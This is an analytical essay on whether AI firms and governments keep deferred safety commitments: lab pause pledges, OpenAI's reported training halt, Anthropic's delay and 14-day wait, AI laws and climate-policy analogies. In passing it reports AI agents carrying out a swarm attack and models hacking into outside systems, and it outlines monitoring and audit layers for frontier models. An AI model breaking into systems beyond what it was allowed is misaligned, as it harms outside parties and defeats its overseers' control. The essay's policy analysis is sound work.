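In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did the same, OpenAI made its promise depend on what rivals do. It revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when it will hold back a dangerous model. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical review by The AI Downside, says the new clause lets the company lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a risky model first. OpenAI said that before making any adjustment it would confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

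OpenAI wrote down the exception before it needed it. If it later uses the exception because a rival has released a risky model, it will be following its stated plan. The exception itself seems to reflect competition more than present bias. But it would count against OpenAI if it used the exception when the rival's model had added little danger.

A single reckless company near the frontier could weaken both OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises. OpenAI may relax its precautions after one careless release by a competitor, and Anthropic need not delay unless all its serious competitors are careful.

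The widest promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, and the pledge had no penalty for breaking it.

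At least two signatories seem to have missed even the first step, publishing a full safety framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (which had signed under its old name, Zhipu) to publish one. Publishing a document is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, so procrastination or lack of interest would explain the failure better than rivalry.

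### The review of July 2026

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, they concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers said this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

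Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI and that several panellists share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, since anyone can compare the pledges' old wording with the new.

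Either competition or present bias could explain why all four companies loosened their promises, since they were competing with one another and their models were approaching dangerous levels at about the same time. The order of events would help distinguish the two explanations. Competition would be the better explanation if each company had loosened its promise soon after a rival did, while present bias would be more likely if each had done so as its own models neared a threshold.

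### Calls to slow down together

As they weakened these pledges, the companies also began to say that the world might need to slow down. In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause.

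The institute's reviewers were unimpressed because each call to pause applied only if many companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals also did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The AI Daily Brief reports that more than 1,100 AI workers then signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request that the American government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was a request for the means to slow down, so a company could support it without slowing down. If the tools were built, though, the companies would lose one of their best reasons for refusing to slow down.

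By September, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, without waiting for anyone else. Limits on the pace of progress were to come later and depended on coordination, first between companies and then between governments. Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had started work, so Anthropic has kept its promise on access so far.

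Learning explains the September essay fairly well, because Amodei named two recent events that had changed his mind. The heads of three rivals endorsed a slower pace that same month, and they had much less to lose by endorsing it than by slowing down alone. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test advanced models before release when that month's alarm began. The talks grew out of a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. This suggests that the companies were not interested in common rules only because of bad publicity.

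### OpenAI's halt in August

OpenAI seems to have done more than talk about pausing. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Researchers had rated the model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of their work, without warning.

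Voss writes for a small news site, so the details deserve some caution. If they are right, this is the clearest case of an AI company's trigger working as intended. A present-biased company should have found an excuse not to act, because the losses were immediate and fell on paying customers. Competition should also have pushed OpenAI to find one, since rivals were still training.

But OpenAI was responding to a danger it had already seen. That summer, its own agents carried out the swarm attack that helped change Amodei's mind. Once a danger is visible, the benefit of stopping feels almost as immediate as the downside, so even a present-biased company may pause. The halt is therefore encouraging evidence that companies will stop after a frightening event, but much weaker evidence that they would stop after an ambiguous test. It would help to know how long OpenAI stopped and what it required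 before resuming, because a company that stopped for safety should be able to name something it fixed.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. The company had decided to require better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment.

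Anthropic began the pause before telling the public, so it had no time to enjoy the credit for a promise and reconsider before acting on it.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The company calls this an experiment. It would like the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days.

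The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, estimated how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Median estimate of the delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Other research continues |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work | The wait continues throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development |
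| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. A six-week wait gains two or three days, presumably because researchers keep improving their methods and can use the improvements when the run starts. A repeated wait gains more because it delays the models that would have helped build their successors.

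In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Even the longest of these delays is well short of that. On these median estimates, the industry-wide rule he wants would gain five months at most.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He supposes that there will be six more generations of models before Anthropic loses control. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days of delay, even if progress stopped completely during each one. Lifland's figure is much smaller because it accounts for the work that would continue. Häggström objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally.

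Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that critics should also count the other sacrifices, including the transfer of researchers. Lifland also welcomes the 14-day wait as practice. His estimates measure only the time gained, so they leave out any improvement in security or alignment that Anthropic makes during that time.

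Both sides may be right, because the delay could shrink Anthropic's lead considerably while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it significantly hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes does not. He also thinks that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic encourages others to race.

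The delay casts some doubt on the reasoning behind the February revision. Anthropic decided it could wait six weeks even though its rivals had not stopped and its new policy did not require it to wait. Competition evidently leaves a company some room to slow down alone. Present bias does not explain the decision either, since the drawbacks of waiting came before any benefit. Amodei's explanation that the company had raised its standards is plausible, but Anthropic would also have given up little by waiting if it had been short of computing power or not ready to train, and outsiders cannot easily tell. Evidence that it left chips idle or turned down a chance to start in November would strengthen the case that the delay was a sacrifice.

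January will provide a better test, because the minimum delay Amodei set for new security and alignment work could end before that work is finished. In that case, Anthropic would have to wait longer to meet its higher standard, and starting on time anyway would suggest that it mainly wanted to be seen to delay. Anthropic could make its decision much easier to judge by publishing the standard before it begins training.

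The 14-day wait will test Anthropic every time it finishes a frontier model, because its researchers will have to hold off using a better tool than any they have had before, perhaps just after a competitor has released something stronger. If the company drops the wait only when it is behind, competition will be the most likely reason. Present bias will be harder to dismiss if it makes exceptions even with a comfortable lead.

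## What governments did with AI rules that were to start later

An AI company can rewrite its own safety policy, but a government usually has to pass a second law to undo the first. AI laws that take effect months or years after they pass are therefore the closest thing to a test of a deferred pause. The comparison is loose because these laws mostly require companies to test, document or explain their systems, and none of the laws below orders a halt to training.

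The likely signs of a reversal depend on its cause. New leaders who never wanted a rule would drop it soon after taking office. Legislators who are only waiting for technical standards would move the start date without changing the duties. If lobbying is the cause, companies would get the changes they asked for. Ministers worried about foreign competition would be willing to act if other countries did. Present bias is the best explanation only if the same leaders back out as the start date approaches, even though they have learned nothing new that is relevant.

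| Rule | Promised | Planned start | What happened | Stated reason | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | August 2024 | August 2026; August 2027 for AI built into products | EU postponed them in July 2026 | Late standards and national authorities | Due December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | Started on time | None needed | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
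| EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | July 2026 | December 2026 | Started on time | None needed | In force |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | February 2026 | State moved it to June 2026, then replaced it | Too aggressive; needed a better balance | Lighter law due January 2027 |
| UK frontier AI bill | July 2024 | No date set | Ministers kept putting it off | Britain could lose access to foreign models | No bill; narrower powers proposed in a cybersecurity bill |
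| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | Started on time, without fines | Companies needed time to adapt | In force; no fines before late January 2027 |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | In stages from early 2024 | New president revoked it in January 2025 | Barrier to innovation | No binding replacement |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Started on time | None needed | In force |
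| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not yet due | None needed | Still on schedule |

### Europe postponed one set of duties and kept another

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, delayed those dates by 16 and 12 months respectively. It took effect six days before the first of these high-risk duties would have started.

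EU legislators gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, so companies had no agreed way to show that they complied, and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. The European Commission had given the same reasons in its proposal, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 19 November 2025.

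A delay was probably sensible by the summer of 2026, but the standards had already been late a year earlier. In July 2025, after dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year delay, a Commission spokesman said that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay. National governments also caused part of the problem, through what looks more like procrastination than bad luck. They had until August 2025 to name their authorities, many missed the deadline, and they then voted for more time partly because the authorities were not ready.

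Late standards also don't explain everything in the omnibus, which changed more than the dates. It moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach and into separate rules, and it weakened companies' duty to train staff from ensuring that they understand AI to supporting that understanding. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, a minister called the omnibus a decisive step towards a more competitive EU. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that the Trump administration had lobbied against the AI Act and that Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in its rollout. The missing standards explain most of the delay, but lobbying and fear of foreign competition better explain the other concessions to companies.

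The omnibus could also encourage companies to rush high-risk systems to market. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the duties start, it can generally keep selling the same model to private customers without meeting those duties, as long as the design stays the same. The longer the delay, the more systems qualify. A company could release a new hiring tool in November 2027 to qualify, much as an AI company might start one last training run before a pause.

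The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it decided that the standards were ready, with a final date in case it never did. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. This leaves less room for dispute, but if the standards are late again in 2027, companies will be able to ask for another delay on the same grounds.

The duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the frontier models, did start on time, on 2 August 2025 (CMS, 2026). Companies have to document their models, and those with the most capable ones also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU kept the start date even though the guidance for these duties was late too. A code of practice due in May 2025 appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties began.

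That date was easier to keep because the code was only weeks late, the duties covered few companies, and the Commission's own AI Office would enforce them, so the EU did not have to wait for 27 governments. The EU also started the duties a year before the penalties. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement in August 2026 and warns its members not to read the omnibus as a general slowdown.

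The omnibus also banned AI systems that undress people in photographs or make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in December 2026, five months after the law passed. Voters could see the harm, and few companies wanted to defend such systems in public. Legislators could therefore relax one part of the Act and tighten another in a single vote. A general loss of interest in regulating AI would not easily explain this.

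A new company can quickly change a government's mind, as happened in France. Kraus reports that France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022, then joined Germany and Italy 18 months later in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the Act could kill the company. Macron was president throughout, so a change of leader does not explain the reversal. France alone could not stop the rules, and they started on schedule.

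### Colorado delayed its law, then replaced it

Colorado passed the first broad AI law in any American state in May 2024. It required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators couldn't agree on any changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session later that year they only delayed the law to June 2026.

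Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, arguing that the law was unconstitutional and that America's success in the AI race depended on removing such barriers. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold on 27 April. Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the original law would have started. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new law as lighter and notes that the 2024 version will never take effect.

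Under the new law, companies must tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them. People can also correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review if the decision goes against them, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, an official summary (Vivek, 2026).

Colorado had the same governor and main sponsor when it passed its AI law in 2024 and when it replaced that law in 2026, so turnover does not explain the change. The sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said of the first law that "it was pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). A lawsuit added pressure, but legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024.

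Polis had never been enthusiastic about the law, and Kraus notes that by 2025 he supported a federal ban on state AI laws. The late start let Rodriguez get the law passed and let Polis sign it with almost two years left to get it changed. The state backed out twice as the date approached, which looks like present bias but is closer to the deferred plans in Jackson and Yariv's work. Those plans win votes from people who want different things and are then abandoned when the group votes again. Lobbying probably contributed to the state's reversals too.

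Business groups have already asked for a third delay. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the duties should start no earlier than 12 months after the state publishes its detailed rules. The attorney general's draft rules kept the date of 1 January 2027, but the covering letter said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objected that this statement does not bind later enforcement decisions, and asked the state to write the policy into the rules if it could not move the date. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January as the start date. Until 2030, companies that break the law will usually have 60 days to fix the violation, according to 葉 (2026) in the Taiwanese report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

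The Chamber reasonably argues that companies cannot prepare for rules they have not seen. Europe had the same problem. If a legislature sets a date but leaves the details for later, and the details are late, everyone has a defensible reason to postpone. This would be a serious weakness in a law that ordered a pause once a model failed a safety test, if the law passed before anyone had written the test.

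### Britain set no date and South Korea set no fines

The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but did not say when. Kraus says it was still delaying in 2025, though it published a plan for AI's economic opportunities that year. Breese found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

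On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a law to slow frontier AI. He told the BBC that a law would be counterproductive if it meant Britain lost access to frontier models, which companies develop first in the United States and later in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

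The stated reason is foreign competition, specifically dependence on other countries' companies. This is plausible because an American company could withhold a model from Britain and lose little of its income. But the EU passed a law for these companies on its own. Its market is much larger than Britain's, so companies have more reason to comply, and the law's duties do not force anyone to slow down. A British law that required only testing and disclosure would probably carry a much smaller risk than Reynolds described.

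The British government seems to accept some of this. In October, it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Ministers may therefore believe that Britain, acting alone, can inspect frontier companies but not slow them down. If so, they should support a slowdown that included the United States, and outsiders could hold them to that position.

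Present bias and disagreement inside the government could both have contributed to the earlier delays. It is hard to tell, because the promise had no date. Ministers could always intend to introduce the bill in the next session without clearly breaking their word.

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and started on 22 January 2026 as planned. But the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt. The largest possible fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

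A new president, Lee Jae-myung, took office between the vote and the start date, but Lee's party already had a majority in the assembly that passed the law, so turnover is a weak explanation for the grace period. A grace period may be a sound response to an unfamiliar law if it eventually ends. It also has an advantage over a postponement, because the duties are already in place and the government can begin to enforce them without another vote.

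### A new president revoked the American order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the clearest case of a new president cancelling his predecessor's AI rules. It required companies to tell the government when they were training the largest models and to share the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

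Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and a president can revoke a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress. Kraus argues that the change of president also weakened safety policy abroad, because American officials had led much of the international work. Kraus adds that this cannot explain everything, since France had changed its mind earlier.

The new administration then tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Squire Patton Boggs describes the Colorado case as the first time the federal government acted against a state AI law under that order. A state's law can therefore become open to federal challenge after a presidential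 election, even if most of the state's voters backed the losing candidate, as Colorado's did.

The White House also asked Congress to override state laws permanently. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy, summarises the proposal as a single national standard without new regulatory bodies, and in July listed it as not enacted. By contrast, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar companies from releasing advanced models that had not gone through a government testing programme. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

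### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026, Trump had softened his opposition to AI rules somewhat. In its July 2025 action plan, the White House had called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". On 29 September 2026, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

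Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies with frontier models should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
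- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of these requires a company to slow down, although the heads of four AI companies had endorsed a slower pace 17 days earlier. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

The accord stakes the companies' reputations but meets only half of Schelling's condition for that to work, because the public can see the promise but may not see whether it is kept. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders might never find out if a company ignored an auditor's warning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had already brushed aside internal safety warnings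 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. It gives no date or trigger, so this commitment, like Britain's promise, is almost impossible to break. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Both could accept the same wording because it left binding rules to a later government.

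Trump had never promised stricter rules, so the accord did not break a promise. It may slightly strengthen American policy, because the Biden order had not required companies to hire outside auditors. Both the accord and OpenAI's reported halt in August came after visible failures.

### Rules that started on time

California's SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements. AI Law Tracker lists it as due to start on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law goes further by requiring yearly audits by an independent third party, according to 葉.

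These laws have survived a hostile federal government so far, which is some evidence that deferred AI rules can last. But they require fairly little. The leading companies had safety frameworks before California required them, so they could comply with few changes, and even a present-biased government has little reason to drop a rule that is easy to follow.

The provisions that would have cost companies the most also tended to be dropped before the bills became law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill that would have required companies to be able to shut down their models. The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is the closest any of these states came to a pause, but the version Governor Hochul negotiated dropped the ban. Anyone who counts only the laws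 that passed will overestimate how well governments keep promises that are expensive for companies, because companies had already defeated the most expensive ones.

California postponed the start of a separate law on labelling AI-generated content from January to August 2026, while extending it to large online platforms. The same state, under the same governor, kept one start date and postponed another, which suggests that the details of a rule matter as much as the politics of the place.

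### How little so few cases can prove

Seven of these rules had planned start dates that have now passed. This count includes the labelling law but excludes the American order, which was already partly in force when Trump revoked it. Governments postponed three of the seven and started four on time, one of them without fines. If the seven were a random sample from a large number of similar promises, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of postponement would be about 10 to 82 per cent.

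Even that range is too narrow, because the cases influenced one another. American pressure affected both Europe and Colorado, and ministers in different countries were reading the same news about competition with China. Most of the reversals also have more than one plausible cause. Turnover clearly explains the American order, and late standards explain much of the European delay, but nobody can tell how far Colorado's legislators were swayed by lobbying and how far they sincerely changed their minds without knowing what they said in private.

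All of these cases can be explained without making present bias the main cause. It best explains small failures that made later delays reasonable, such as some European governments' failure to appoint their authorities on time. It could have a larger effect on decisions about a pause, because the immediate losses would be much larger.

Three more cases will come in January 2027. The Colorado and New York laws are both due to start on January 1, and South Korea's government will be free to begin imposing fines three weeks later.

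## How climate policy has tried to bind future governments

Governments have been making deferred promises about carbon emissions for much longer than about AI, so there has been time to see what their successors did. Many of these promises resemble a deferred pause. Polborn (2020) notes that economists often recommend a carbon tax that starts low and rises over decades, which leaves most of the sacrifice to future governments.

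### Why investors doubt a carbon price

A wind farm takes many years to pay for itself, so a company will build one only if it believes that polluting will stay expensive. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) explains that once a high carbon tax has persuaded companies to invest, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices, redistribute income or win an election, so companies that expect the cut do not invest.

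In an invented example that ignores discounting, a wind farm costs £100 million to build and almost nothing to run. It will earn £120 million if the tax stays and £70 million if the government cuts it, so investors will build only if they think the tax has at least a 60 per cent chance of surviving. Once the wind farm is finished, its owner will keep it running either way, so the government can cut the tax to make electricity cheaper without losing the wind farm. If investors put the tax's chance of surviving at 50 per cent, the government would need to set it about a fifth higher to persuade them to build, and would then be more tempted to cut it.

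As in the flood-plain problem, a later government need not be short-sighted to change the policy, in this case by lowering a carbon tax. Hirth explains that once companies have made their investments, such as wind farms, the tax does less to reduce emissions and more to reduce energy use, so the best tax is lower.

In 2011, the British government said that the minimum carbon price for power stations would rise to £30 a tonne by 2020 and £70 by 2030. Three years later, the same chancellor froze the British part of the charge at £18, because the European carbon price had turned out much lower than expected and British industry was paying far more than its competitors. Investors who had relied on the £70 price still lost out.

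Coal's share of British electricity fell from 40 per cent in 2012 to 7 per cent in 2017. The carbon charge probably helped despite the freeze, because a power company can switch from a coal plant to an existing gas plant as soon as coal becomes more expensive, and it only needs to trust this year's price to do so.

### Three kinds of remedy

Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, review three ways to make promises about future carbon policy more believable. A government can pass a long-term framework law, hand decisions to an independent agency, or give investors a financial stake that a later government would have to take away to break the promise. They call these remedies "palliative" because usually nobody outside a government can force it to keep its word. They also warn that a firmer commitment makes it harder to respond to new information.

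| Case | Main remedy | How a later government can back out | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Act | Framework law with an advisory committee | Repeal it, or keep it and drop the policies | In force after 18 years, but the Conservatives promise to repeal it |
| Australian carbon price | Ordinary law | Repeal it | Repealed after two years |
| EU carbon market reserve | Automatic rule | Persuade the EU's legislators to change the rule | Running since 2019, with changes to the market around it |
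| UK contracts for difference | Contracts with investors | Pay compensation, or pass a law to cancel them | Governments have honoured existing contracts |

### The UK Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 required emissions in 2050 to be at least 80 per cent below their 1990 level. A Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019. The Act also requires five-year caps on the country's emissions, called carbon budgets, which Parliament normally sets about 12 years ahead. An independent committee recommends the budgets and reports on progress every year. Ministers must publish plans for meeting the budgets and respond to the committee's reports, but they can set a budget above or below the committee's advice if both Houses of Parliament approve, according to ECIU's *Analysis*.

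For *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act*, Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan (2018) interviewed 33 officials, politicians, business people and experts about what the Act had changed. Many described a steadier political debate, with regular reports that ministers had to answer and evidence that all sides used. Civil servants could also point to the law when ministers were reluctant to act. Owen Paterson, a climate sceptic, became environment secretary in 2012 and made more work for the officials writing the country's first climate adaptation programme, but they still published it in 2013 because the Act required it.

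A harder test came in 2011, when the Treasury led opposition to the fourth carbon budget. Parliament passed the budget, but its opponents won a promise to review it later, when ministers would supposedly know more about what other countries were doing. In that review, the committee found no reason to change its advice, and the government kept the budget. This is a sensible way to handle claims that circumstances may change, because the opponents got their review but an independent body examined the evidence.

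The Act did much less to make governments adopt the policies needed to meet the budgets. A former political adviser told Fankhauser and colleagues that ministers backed the law but had scrapped nearly every policy meant to deliver it. The plan for the fifth budget took 15 months to appear, and the law set no firm deadline for it. Most interviewees thought investors needed more certainty about policies than the Act gave them. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), a later article on expert interviews, reports that respondents disagreed about whether the Act protected enough against backsliding.

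The courts have given the UK's Climate Change Act 2008 more force. The High Court ruled in 2022, and again in 2024, that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. Ministers had to write better plans, but the court did not order them to cut emissions by any particular amount.

The Act's own effect on emissions is hard to determine. Low-carbon sources rose from 20 per cent of British electricity in 2008 to 45 per cent in 2016. The people interviewed agreed that the Act was a major cause, but many of them had worked on climate policy and may have been inclined to credit the Act. Emissions were already falling before 2008, and an older subsidy scheme paid for much of the new wind power. The recession and an accounting change that took almost 300 million tonnes off the British total also made the first two budgets easy to meet.

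*Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* compares 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and suggests that climate laws do have some effect. Each new law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78 per cent a year in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent a year after that. Acts of parliament and countries with a strong rule of law accounted for most of the effect, as one would expect if laws that are harder to undo work better. But countries may pass such acts when they are already determined to cut emissions, and a statistical comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the law from the effect of that determination.

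### A promise to repeal the Act

Only three members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Bill in 2008. In October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) criticises her announcement in detail.

The vote on the seventh carbon budget in June 2026 showed how far the parties had moved apart. The budget limits emissions for 2038 to 2042 to the equivalent of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level (Miliband, 2026). The Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93, with no Conservative or Reform UK member in favour (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 for a motion regretting the budget (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026).

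Badenoch has since used a commitment device of her own. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*, reports that from 27 November nobody can stand as a Conservative candidate without agreeing to support the repeal. Badenoch said she did not want to hear MPs complain after the election that they had not known the plan, so she evidently expects some of them to have second thoughts. Such a covenant can make a promise to undo a commitment as believable as the original commitment.

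The Labour government that passed the seventh budget may also struggle to keep to it. In October, BusinessGreen's *'Climate climbdown'* (2026) reported on a letter from campaigners who feared that decisions on an oilfield, electric cars, Heathrow airport and heat pumps could together breach the budgets. The decisions were imminent and the seventh budget was more than 11 years away, so a minister could sincerely support the budget and still make each of these exceptions.

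Even so, the Act has lasted through five general elections and two changes of governing party. It had strong support from both main parties at the start, which Australia's carbon price never had.

### Australia's two-year carbon price

Before the 2010 election, the Australian prime minister, Julia Gillard, said there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. She then needed support from the Greens to stay in office, and in July 2012 she introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, made a "pledge in blood" to repeal it. He won the 2013 election and repealed the carbon price in July 2014.

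Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo estimated in 2014 that Australia's carbon price had reduced emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes over its two years, or roughly 1 to 1.5 per cent of national emissions. Some companies seem to have treated the price as temporary. Hydro Tasmania, a state-owned power company, ran down its reservoirs to sell more electricity while the price was in force. This was profitable, but it did nothing to keep emissions down afterwards.

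The design also gave few people a reason to defend the carbon price. Gillard's government had compensated households through tax cuts and higher benefits, and Abbott let them keep most of this money when he abolished the price. Companies could not save their fixed-price permits for later years, so nobody held a large stock that repeal would have made worthless. If the government had already sold permits for later years, their owners would have had a reason to fight the repeal and perhaps a claim for compensation.

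Abbott also tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public body that lends to clean-energy projects, but the Senate refused. The corporation may have outlasted the carbon price because it offered finance and featured far less in the election campaign.

### Advisers, agencies and automatic rules

*Credible carbon policy* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2003) proposed an independent energy or carbon agency, modelled on central banks. An agency that did not have to win elections would have less reason to cut a carbon price after companies had invested.

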